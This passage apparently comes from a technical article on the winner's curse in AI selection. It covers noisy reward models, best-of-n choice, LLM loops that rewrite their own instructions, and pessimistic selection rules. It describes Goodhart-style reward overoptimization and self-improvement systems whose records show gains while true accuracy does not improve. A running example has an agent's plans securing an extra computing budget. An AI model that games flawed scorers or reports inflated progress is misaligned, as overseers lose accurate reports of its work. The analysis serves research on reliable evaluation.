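The 2006 paper had reported an overstatement of only 0.22σ at a gap of 1σ, which Smith and Winkler traced to an error in their simulation. The withdrawn figures closely match the winner's score minus the true value of the *best* option. This difference is smaller than the overstatement because the winner is sometimes not the best option, and then its own true value is lower.

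### Splitting the lead into value and error

In practice candidates differ in value and the scores contain error, so the winner's lead is a mixture of the two. Let true values vary normally among all the candidates, with average m and standard deviation τ, and let the errors be normal and independent, as before. The winner of n candidates then leads the average by

> score lead = κₙ·√(τ² + σ²).

To find the real part, consider what a score implies about value. When value and error are normal, the average true value of candidates with score s lies on a straight line:

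> E[v | s] = m + r·(s − m), where r = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The slope r is the covariance of value and score, τ², divided by the variance of the scores. This is the *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that is variance in true value. The agent picks the winner by looking at nothing but scores, so the line applies to the winner too, and

> real gain = r × score lead.

With τ = 1, σ = 2 and 100 candidates, the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24. κₙ is 2.51, so the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is 5.6. The reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so only 1.1 of that lead is real. A perfect scorer would have picked a candidate better than the average by κₙτ, or 2.5.

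| Candidates | Winner's lead in score | Real gain | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Only 20% of the *apparent lead* is real, which is how far to discount the winner's score. The agent still obtains 45% of the *possible gain*, which measures how well the selection works. This second share is the square root of the reliability. It is larger because it compares the real gain of about 1.1 with the possible gain of 2.5, while the first compares it with the apparent lead of 5.6, which the error has inflated. Neither share depends on the number of candidates, because drawing more of them increases the real gain and the overstatement in the same proportion, at least as long as the errors stay normally distributed.

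Halving the error to σ = 1 would raise the reliability to 50%, and the real gain with 100 candidates would rise to 1.8. With the original error, the agent would need about 16,000 candidates to get the same gain.

Plant and animal breeders use the same formula, the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S. S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd average, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is how far their offspring exceed that average. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 liters more milk than the herd average, and the heritability is 0.3, the daughters give about 3 liters above average. The other 7 liters came from feed, weather and other causes that the daughters don't inherit.

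Under the normal model, the share of the possible gain that selection achieves equals the correlation between score and true value, so it can be predicted from a correlation that evaluators often publish. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all prompts, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selecting by the judge's scores gained 21% of what perfect selection would have gained over a random pick, which is close to the 27% predicted from the same-prompt correlation and far below the 47% predicted from the overall one. Ties may explain the remaining gap, since the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a test with pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the share from 21% to 61%, so side-by-side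 comparison can make verdicts more correct as well as steadier.

Even when much of the winner's lead is real, a small advantage can account for very little of it. In the database agent example, plans with the extra budget have a 1-point average advantage, and τ and σ are both 10 points. The best-scoring of 100 plans leads by about 35 points, and half of this, roughly 18 points, is real. But plans with the extra budget still win only 54% of the time, so their advantage contributes about 0.04 points of the 18, and the rest comes from other differences between the plans.

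### Correcting the score leaves the choice as it was

An agent that knows its scores are noisy can correct them with the line above, which pulls every score toward the average and keeps only the share r of each candidate's distance from it. In the example with 100 candidates, this reduces the winner's lead from 5.6 to 1.1, which is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) recommends this remedy, following Smith and Winkler, who called for combining each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing.

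But if the agent shrinks all scores by the same factor, their order stays the same, and it chooses the same candidate as before. Several readers who commented on Muehlhauser's article noticed this and asked when the correction would ever change a decision. One answer is that some scores may be noisier than others and need more shrinkage, which can reorder the candidates. The next section covers this case.

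The agent may also compare the winner with something outside the pool. Suppose the company already has a migration plan known to be worth 80. The agent's own drafts average 70, its scores have a reliability of 20%, and its best draft scores 95. The corrected value of that draft is 75, so the agent should keep the existing plan, even though the draft's raw score was 15 points higher. Correction can therefore make an agent more reluctant to act on a new idea, but it doesn't change the chance that the one with extra resources ranks first among the new ideas.

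Overstating the winner's value and choosing the wrong option are thus different harms. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them with an identity for experiments that compare several treatments. The *regret*, or the value lost by not choosing the best option, equals the winner's score minus its own true value, minus the difference between that score and the best option's true value. The score cancels. With 100 candidates, τ = 1 and σ = 2, the winner's score is 4.5 above its own true value and 3.1 above that of the best candidate, so the regret is 1.4. Shrinking the scores removes the overstatement of 4.5 but does not change the regret. With three equal options, the regret is zero however much the winner's score overstates its value.

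In their simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the best method depended on the goal. Uncorrected averages were best for minimizing regret, because they use all the data to pick the winner. When the treatments were nearly equal, the best way to remove the overstatement was to pick the winner using one part of the data and estimate its effect using the rest.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

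*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026) measures both harms in AI systems that improve themselves by selection. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, or generation, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system tested these on a fixed selection set of 16 to 256 questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

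Here the true value of an instruction is its accuracy on all questions of that kind, and the score error comes from which questions happen to be in the selection set. With 16 questions, a single answer moves the score by about 6 points. To estimate the true values, Hu and Tang also tested instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection. In some runs they tested every candidate this way, not only the winners.

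Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least 75% of first-round candidates did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points.

To check the split of the lead, Hu and Tang divided the 600 questions in two, picked each generation's best candidate on one part and measured its lead again on the other. With 16 questions for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over its generation was real. Across nine settings and several sizes of selection set, the normal formula predicted this share with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. Using the measured distribution of effects instead of a normal one reduced the error to 3.4 points. (The predictions used the same data as the measurements, so they test the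 form of the model more than its power to forecast.)

The formula implies a range that wide. For the larger model on Banking77, the true effects of a generation's rewrites had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, while testing on 16 questions leaves an error of several points in each score. Reliability is then at most a few percent. On TREC the rewrites differed by about 7 points, so far more of the lead was real.

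Hu and Tang then ran a preregistered study, fixing their hypotheses and tests in advance. In the next table, *inflation* is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and *real gain* is its held-out accuracy minus that of the starting instruction. All figures are percentage points averaged over eight runs with greedy acceptance.

| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
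|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with the small selection set and 1 to 5 points with the large one. The drop was statistically significant in three settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Real gains rose clearly only on TREC. On the other two tasks, better measurement made the scores more accurate but didn't lead to better instructions, presumably because the models had written few that were improvements.

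Newer models and more elaborate methods had the same problem. GEPA is a program that evolves instructions for language models and returns the version with the best validation score. Hu and Tang started it from a strong instruction, with 16 validation questions and current Qwen models. The validation scores implied gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

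### Rules that demand stronger evidence

If most changes are harmful, a measured improvement is weak evidence of a real one. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The reliability, or the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from true differences, is 25/(25 + 100), or 20%. A rewrite with a measured gain of 20 points is 25 points above average. Only a fifth of that difference, or 5 points, is expected to be real, so the rewrite's expected true effect is -5 + 5 = 0. The best rule for a single decision is therefore to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain is more than 20 points, whereas greedy acceptance means accepting any measured gain above zero.

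Without such a threshold, a system can decline while its records show only progress. Hu and Tang prove this for a simple case in which every rewrite is equally harmful and each generation uses fresh questions. Suppose each rewrite lowers true accuracy by 2 points and the errors are again 10 points. The best of four rewrites then appears to improve accuracy 89% of the time. Accepted rewrites show an average measured gain of nearly 10 points, while true accuracy falls by about 1.8 points per generation. Testing more candidates makes this worse, because the largest error is then more likely to exceed the 2-point loss.

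The acceptance rule also adds bias, even with one candidate. Suppose a rewrite makes the result 10 points worse, and the evaluator's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Greedy acceptance adopts the rewrite only when the error in its favor exceeds 10 points. This happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages about 15 points.

Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules. One used the threshold just described, calibrated on earlier runs. Another chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. In decisions made one at a time on 16 fresh questions, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average. The calibrated rule did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance.

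Although both stricter rules had an advantage in single decisions, neither beat greedy acceptance over complete runs. With 16 questions, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and the confirmation rule 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the stricter rules are worse.

A likely reason is that the complete runs used the same questions in every generation. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which becomes an unplanned threshold that later rewrites have to beat. In the runs where Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on held-out questions, 61% of candidates appeared to be improvements in the first generation and 1.7% after the tenth. When they drew new questions each generation in one small experiment, the system adopted twice as many rewrites but ended with a smaller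 real gain, 14 points instead of 21. They call this possible threshold effect lock-in, but did not isolate it from other explanations.

The steady decline that the simple case predicts did not clearly occur either. Early runs on Banking77 lost 5.4 points, but the preregistered runs lost only 0.6 points, which could have been chance, even though their scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points. For a system that keeps its selection set, the more typical failure was a large apparent gain with no real change.

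### Measuring the real gain

Scoring the winner again, on evidence that did not influence its selection, corrects the overstatement. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection questions, the apparent gain was too high by 10.8 points on average. Testing only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 new questions removed this bias, using a tenth of the resources of the original search. The typical error of the estimated gain (its root-mean-square error) fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the scores required no new tests and removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points.

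An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Confirming a small advantage takes much more data. If two instructions lead to different results on a tenth of the questions, it takes about 4,000 questions for a 1-point difference in accuracy to reach twice its standard error.

The same approach works for best-of-n selection when the scorer's error is noise that is independent for each grade. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows how to apply it to a fixed table of scores, such as three independent grades for each candidate. The method picks a winner using two of the grades and evaluates it with the third, then repeats the selection and evaluation until each grade has been held out once. The average of the three evaluations is an unbiased estimate of the average score the scorer would give a winner chosen on two grades.

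It does not estimate how good a winner chosen on all three grades will be. Shah and Li prove that no calculation from the same table can do so without bias for every kind of score. Their proof uses pass/fail grades. The average of anything computed from K grades per candidate is a polynomial of degree at most K in each candidate's pass rate, while the average true value of a winner chosen on J grades is a polynomial of degree J + 1. The two can be equal for all pass rates only if J is smaller than K, so the choice must leave out at least one grade. Alternatively, one more grade, given only to the winner after the choice, is enough to make an unbiased estimate possible.

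Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. For two equally good candidates with 100 grades each, Shah and Li's formulas imply that their unbiased method has a mean squared error more than three times that of simply taking the higher of the two average grades, which is slightly optimistic. An evaluator who wants the most accurate single estimate may therefore prefer the biased one. The unbiased estimate is more useful to someone who averages over many selections, because averaging cancels random errors but not bias.

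Scoring the candidates again with the same scorer can't remove persistent error. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, with τ = 1 and σ = 2, the winner's score is 5.6 above the average. If all of the error is fresh, the winner's second score is expected to be 1.1 above the average, which matches the real gain. If half of the error variance is persistent, the expected lead is 3.4, three times the real gain. If all of it is persistent, the second score is 5.6 above the average again. In a simulation with a score noise of 0.4, Shah and Li found that a correlation of 0.4 between repeated scores was enough to make their method overrate the selected candidates by 0.18.

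A separately trained evaluator doesn't solve this if it makes similar mistakes. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied programs that assign refugees to cities to help more of them find work. They built a simulation in which no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method that judged the chosen assignments by a statistical model's predictions showed employment gains of around 60% anyway. They also proved that false gains can persist when one model makes the choice and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it, because simplifications shared by both models can produce the same errors. The held-out tests in Hu and Tang's study avoided this problem by checking the models' answers against known correct ones.

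## What happens when some actions are scored less reliably than others?

If some scores contain larger errors than others, picking the highest score favors the actions with the larger errors. This effect grows with the number of candidates and can easily outweigh a small advantage in true value. An agent that drafts many candidates can even end up with a worse action than a random pick would give it, even if every error is normally distributed with a mean of zero. The agent can correct for this by trusting unreliable scores less, but it needs to know how unreliable each score is.

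### Fifty familiar actions against fifty unfamiliar ones

Suppose an agent can choose among 50 familiar actions, each worth 0.1, and 50 unfamiliar ones, each worth 0. Its scorer's errors are normally distributed and average zero for both kinds, but their standard deviation is 1 for familiar actions and 2 for unfamiliar ones, perhaps because the scorer's training data contained few of the unfamiliar kind.

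The expected maximum of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25. The best familiar score therefore averages 0.1 + 2.25, or about 2.3, and the best unfamiliar score averages 2 × 2.25, or 4.5. An unfamiliar action gets the highest score about 99% of the time, although every unfamiliar action is worse than every familiar one. Picking the action with the highest score yields an average value of about 0.001, compared with 0.05 for picking at random.

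The problem appears only when there are several candidates of each kind. With one familiar action and one unfamiliar one, the familiar action, which is better, still wins 52% of the time. With five of each, a familiar action wins 24% of the time, and with fifty of each, about 1%, compared with 56% when all errors are equally large.

With k candidates of each kind, the less reliable kind B gets a head start over the more reliable kind A of roughly

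> κₖ · (σ_B − σ_A).

Here this is 2.25, more than 20 times the advantage of 0.1, so a difference of less than 5% in the size of the errors would cancel that advantage. For the database agent with 50 plans of each kind, the 1-point advantage of the extra budget disappears if the scorer's errors are 10 points for plans with it and 10.4 points for plans without it. If the plans with the extra budget have the larger errors, the difference adds to their advantage instead. Measuring a difference this small would take about 2,000 plans of each kind with known true values.

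If the scores of unfamiliar actions varied more because the actions differed more in value, the agent would be right to take the one with the top score. But the 100 scores would look the same if the extra spread came from noise, so the agent can't tell from them which is the cause.

### Why an extreme score suggests a large error

Among actions that score 1 in this example, familiar ones outnumber unfamiliar ones by 3 to 2. Among actions that score 4, unfamiliar ones outnumber familiar ones by about 136 to 1. A moderate score is therefore better evidence of a good action than a very high score is. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this argument about people in their 2012 paper *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

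Gui and colleagues prove a general version, which they call "scale beats shift". The logarithm of the probability density of a score s, for an action with true value v and a normal error of size σ, is

> −s²/(2σ²) + s·v/σ² + terms that do not grow with s.

When s is very large, the s² term matters most, and it contains the size of an action's error but not its value. If all errors are the same size, this term is the same for every action and cancels, so value determines which action wins. If error size depends on value and has a single peak, the winner's value approaches the value at which errors are largest. If that value is below the average, selection does worse than a random choice.

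Gui and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring candidate when some scores were less reliable than others. True values were spread evenly around zero, with a standard deviation of 1. In half of the simulations, the worst possible candidate had errors about seven times as large as the best possible one, and in the other half the reverse. They tried six correlations between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and up to 512 candidates. When the best candidates had the largest errors, the winner's value was highest at 512 candidates for all six correlations. When the worst candidates had the largest errors, the winner's value peaked at 4 to 32 candidates and then fell for four of the six. The falls ranged from 0.6 to 1.94. Since no candidate was worth more than 1.73, the largest fall left the winner worth less than the average candidate.

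One of these four scorers ranked the better of two candidates first 83% of the time, which would look good in an ordinary test. For the two highest correlations, the fall did not occur within 512 candidates, though the theorem implies that it eventually will.

In another simulation, errors were largest for the best and worst candidates. The s² terms at the two extremes were equal, so value decided between them, and the winner's value kept rising. Large errors on bad actions are therefore harmful only if good actions don't have equally large errors.

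### When the error depends on the value

Selection can do worse than a random choice only if error and value are related. If they are independent, a higher true value never makes a candidate less likely to win, so the average winner is at least as good as the average candidate. Even the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier only lower the winner's expected value to that of the average candidate.

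Some real reward models do worse than that. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 answers per question from older models such as GPT-4o-mini. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than the answers as a whole. All six were on programming tasks. With the reward model Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Independent errors could produce such a result only by chance, so Starling-7B's errors very probably depend on whether the program is correct.

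Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors that depend on true value explain why strong selection has lowered quality in experiments with reward models whose scores appear to have light tails. They also show that an unbiased scorer with light-tailed errors is not safe if the errors depend on value. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. Nearly all very high scores belong to ordinary candidates with large errors. Among candidates that score above 4, the average true value is about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 if errors had a standard deviation of 2 for every candidate.

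Kwa and colleagues state that the average falls to zero as the threshold rises, but this appears to be a mistake. Errors within the noisy range are normally distributed and equally large, so the highest scores in that range come from candidates near its upper end, and the average approaches 1. The main point still holds, because the average would grow without limit if the errors were independent. For the limit to be zero, the errors would have to be largest for candidates worth zero.

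*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes as the required score rises:

- **No Goodhart effect:** the score continues to track true value among the top candidates, and true value approaches its maximum.
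- **Benign:** the score stops tracking true value among the top candidates, but true value still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- **Strong:** true value falls to its minimum.

When value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them. If c is the covariance of value and error, and both average zero, the average true value of candidates that score above a high threshold t is approximately

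> t · (τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c).

When c = 0, the fraction equals the reliability. A negative c means the scorer tends to underrate good actions and overrate bad ones. If error varies more than value, which the theorem excludes, a negative c can make the fraction negative. With τ = 1 and σ = 2, this happens when the correlation is below −0.5, and stronger selection then makes the result steadily worse. The benign result is therefore less reassuring for a scorer with a reliability of 20%.

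In their example of a strong effect, errors are heavy-tailed and largest for the worst candidates. True value has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. If the heavy-tailed errors were independent of true value, the average true value of candidates scoring above t would return to 1 as t rises, but here it falls to 0. If the chance of an error above x falls as x^(−α), that average falls as t^(−α), so it falls faster when the tails are lighter. This happens because a candidate worth v has an error above x with probability e^(−v(x^α − 1)). With α = 2, errors above 10 come almost entirely from candidates worth no more than a few hundredths, and with α = 4, from candidates worth no more than a few ten-thousandths.

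### Shrinking each score by its own reliability

An agent that knows how large the errors are can correct for them. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study a chooser who sees one noisy score for each of n options and knows the size of each error. If the chooser also knows how true values are distributed, the best rule is to compute the expected true value of each option given its score and take the highest. When value and error are normal, this means shrinking each score toward the average by its own reliability:

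> expected value = m + rᵢ·(sᵢ − m), where rᵢ = τ²/(τ² + σᵢ²).

This can change which action ranks first, unlike shrinking with equal errors. In the earlier example of 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar actions, suppose the true values within each kind now vary with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error | 1 | 2 |
| Best score, on average | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Reliability | 50% | 20% |
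| Best score after shrinking | 1.7 | 1.0 |

An unfamiliar action has the highest raw score 93% of the time, and the top-scoring action is worth about 1.1 on average. After the scores are shrunk, a familiar action has the highest score 97% of the time, and the average value of the top-scoring action rises to about 1.7.

The familiar kind's advantage of 0.1 contributes little to this reversal. If the unfamiliar kind had the advantage instead, a familiar action would still win 90% of the time once the scores were shrunk. The agent gains more from choosing among familiar actions because it can identify the best ones more accurately. Correcting the scores shifts the agent's choices from the kind scored less reliably to the kind scored more reliably, but with either raw or corrected scores, the difference in reliability has much more influence than a small difference in average value.

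The correction also depends on how accurately the agent estimates the size of the errors. If it assumes that both kinds of action have errors of size 1, it shrinks all scores by nearly the same factor and picks the unfamiliar kind about as often as it would by raw score. If it estimates the unfamiliar kind's errors at 1.5 instead of 2, it picks the familiar kind only about six times in ten.

### Subtracting a penalty for unreliability

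Shrinking requires knowing how true values are distributed. A simpler rule subtracts from each score a fixed multiple of its error size, then picks the action with the highest result. Bax and co-authors proposed it in 2012 for online advertising, where the true value is how often people click on an ad, and the system has much more data on some audiences than on others. They showed that a small penalty works better than picking the highest raw score.

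Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that both rules can be arbitrarily bad compared with the best possible rule, even when most of the scores are accurate. In their example for the rule that picks the highest raw score, a few options have enormous errors and many have none. One of the noisy options almost always gets the top score, so the rule in effect picks one of them at random. An agent that ignored the noisy options would get nearly the best option available.

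The penalty rule fails because no single multiple suits all the options. A small multiple leaves options with enormous errors ranked first, while a large one also rules out good options with modest errors. The proof uses one set of options that has both problems, so every multiple fails. The formula for the head start shows a similar conflict, since canceling the head start takes a multiple of 1.54 for 10 noisy candidates and 3.24 for 1,000.

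Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose ignoring the options with the least reliable scores. Their rule draws a random percentage, keeps that percentage of the options with the smallest errors, and picks the one with the highest score. It needs only the order of the error sizes, not the sizes themselves or the distribution of true values. If half of the options have small enough errors, the rule is guaranteed an average of only 1/80 of what a chooser who saw all the true values would get. But unlike with the other two rules, this fraction doesn't shrink as the number of options grows.

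### Pessimistic rules for language models

A reward model's score doesn't come with an estimate of its error, but reward models tend to be less accurate on answers unlike their training data. Some selection rules for language models therefore discount the scores of unusual answers, an approach their designers call *pessimism*.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only a limit on the scorer's average squared error over a model's ordinary answers. A scorer can meet this limit and still make rare, very large errors. Suppose it is exact except on one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 100 points. Its root-mean-square error is 1 point. Such an answer hardly matters when the scorer chooses among ten candidates, but it often wins when there are 10,000. In general, a scorer with a root-mean-square error of ε can be wrong by ε√n on one answer in n.

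Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from best-of-n selection can grow as ε√n. Choosing the best value of n limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Even then, in the worst case, making the scorer's errors a thousand times smaller reduces the loss only a hundredfold, while the best possible selection rule would reduce it a thousandfold.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cutoff and picks an answer at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. This rule can multiply an answer's probability in the model's ordinary output by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 50, the rule returns the overrated answer in the example at most 0.5% of the time, however many candidates it draws. The limit also holds back rare but excellent answers. The best limit depends on the scorer's average error and on how often the model produces good answers,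 and users normally don't know either.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates per question. On school math problems (GSM8K), with a small reward model called OASST as the scorer, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers. The pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and scorer, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Best-of-n was slightly ahead with the two best scorers on GSM8K. These figures use the best setting for each case, which favors the pessimistic rule.

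Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this rule is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead estimate the uncertainty of each answer's score separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike its training examples, so they use the size of its error as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a multiple of it from the score. In theory, this kind of penalty can be arbitrarily bad, although Yu and colleagues prove that it beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model.

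They drew 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B, again with OASST as the scorer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Highest score | Score minus penalty | Smallest penalty, ignoring the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tasks. But on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked even better. On GSM8K, this worked nearly as well as combining typicality with the reward model's score. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from typical answers being better, rather than from weighing each score by its reliability.

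An example from Yu and colleagues is consistent with this. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the required format, while the one the penalty favored was short, correct and in the right format. Typicality is a useful guide when the typical answer is good, but the same penalty would count against an agent's new and better plan because it was new.

Making the network more accurate didn't help either. The versions that best reproduced the reward model's representation led to slightly worse choices, because they also predicted well on unusual answers and so no longer penalized them heavily. How typical an answer is differs from how reliably it is scored, so a better model of typical answers isn't necessarily a better estimate of error.

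*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the amount of pessimism for each prompt, based on how the highest scores are distributed. If many candidates score close to the maximum, which the paper calls a heavy tail, the method uses a cautious rule like that of Huang and colleagues. If high scores are rare, it moves toward a softmax rule, which favors top scores more strongly. In tests with up to 1,024 candidates on math, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the true reward from best-of-n eventually declined, and InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher true rewards than InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues caution that the estimate of the tail is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

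A more basic limit is that the method uses only the scores, and the same scores can come from real differences in value or from error, as with the familiar and unfamiliar actions. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails, but they tested whether the spread of the top scores predicts when limiting the number of candidates would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread got 0.36, while two measures that compare scores with known correct answers got 0.97 and 0.98. An agent can use such measures for actions whose results it has often seen, but it has few known results to compare with the scores of unfamiliar actions.

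## What happens when real systems select harder?

The effect of selecting harder depends on what scores the candidates. If candidates pass or fail a test, drawing more of them raises accuracy only up to a cap that depends on the test's error rates. If a reward model scores them, the winner's true value usually rises and then levels off, but it has fallen when the reward model was poor. If a model scores its own candidates, selection mostly reinforces the answers the model already tends to give, whether or not they are correct.

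### Tests that candidates pass or fail

Suppose an agent keeps writing programs until one passes a test. Let p be the share of its programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs that pass (the true-positive rate) and f the share of incorrect programs that pass (the false-positive rate). Among the programs that pass, the odds of being correct are

> (p/(1 − p)) × (t/f).

The test multiplies the original odds by t/f. The agent keeps the first program that passes, which is a random draw from all programs that would pass, so the odds don't depend on how many drafts came before it.

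Suppose 1% of the agent's programs are correct, and the test passes 95% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones. Passing the test raises the odds that a program is correct from 1:99 to 19:99, so an accepted program is correct 16% of the time. If the agent may write only 10 drafts, it ends up with a correct program 7% of the time, because often none of them passes. With 100 drafts or a million, the figure is 16%. To reach 95%, the agent would need a test with a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, a hundred times lower. This cap doesn't apply to proof checkers, because they accept only valid proofs and so have a false-positive rate of zero.

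A pass-or-fail test also can't rank two candidates that both pass. Suppose the database agent tests each plan by checking that every record would arrive intact. If 1% of its drafts secure the extra computing budget, and plans pass equally often with or without it, then 1% of accepted plans secure it, however many drafts the agent rejects first. The budget affects the choice only if it makes a plan more likely to pass. If it raised the pass rate from 70% to 71%, the odds that an accepted plan secures the budget would rise by 1.4%, and testing more drafts would not raise them further.

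Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first clear statement of this cap for language models. They measured it on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and extended versions of both sets add many more. The researchers accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check whether those programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and used these samples to estimate the accuracy each model would reach with unlimited resampling.

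The weaker a model was, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Even with unlimited draws, several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without this. A weaker model has a lower p, so with the same ratio t/f, its accepted programs have lower odds of being correct, even if its wrong programs pass the tests no more often than other models' do.

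More attempts can also do harm. To show why, Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of how Llama 3.1 8B performs on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. Llama gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The test passes every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones, so passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by four. Among programs that pass, accuracy rises from 87% to 96% on easy tasks but only from 13% to 37% on hard ones. Their figures imply the following results.

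| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct program | Accepts a wrong program | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% |

After two rejections nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so the third attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. In the measured data, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. For some families of models the share of wrong programs grew more slowly, and the best number was much higher when mistakes did little harm.

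The accepted but wrong programs also broke instructions about variable names, comments and line length more often than the correct programs did. The tests did not check whether programs followed these instructions, so resampling did not select for it.

### From a pass mark to an error curve

Most scorers give a grade, which the agent can turn into a pass or fail by setting a pass mark. A higher mark lets through fewer candidates, both correct and incorrect. Plotting t against f for every possible mark gives the scorer's *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). The curve starts at the point where the mark is so high that nothing passes. For any other mark, t/f is the slope of the straight line from this starting point to that mark's point on the curve.

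Best-of-n selection works like a pass mark that rises with n, because the winner of a larger pool has a higher score. As n grows, the result depends increasingly on the slope at the very start of the curve. Florian Dorner and co-authors worked this out in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025), proving that the curve determines the accuracy of both best-of-n and resampling with a pass mark on any given question, and that the two methods approach the same limit. For the same average number of draws, resampling does better.

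They also proved that results from a few draws generally can't predict the results from many. Suppose half of the candidates are correct. At a moderate passing mark, 50% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones pass, so an accepted candidate is correct 98% of the time. At a much stricter mark, 0.1% of each kind pass, so an agent that selects that hard is correct only 50% of the time, and its earlier results would not have predicted the drop.

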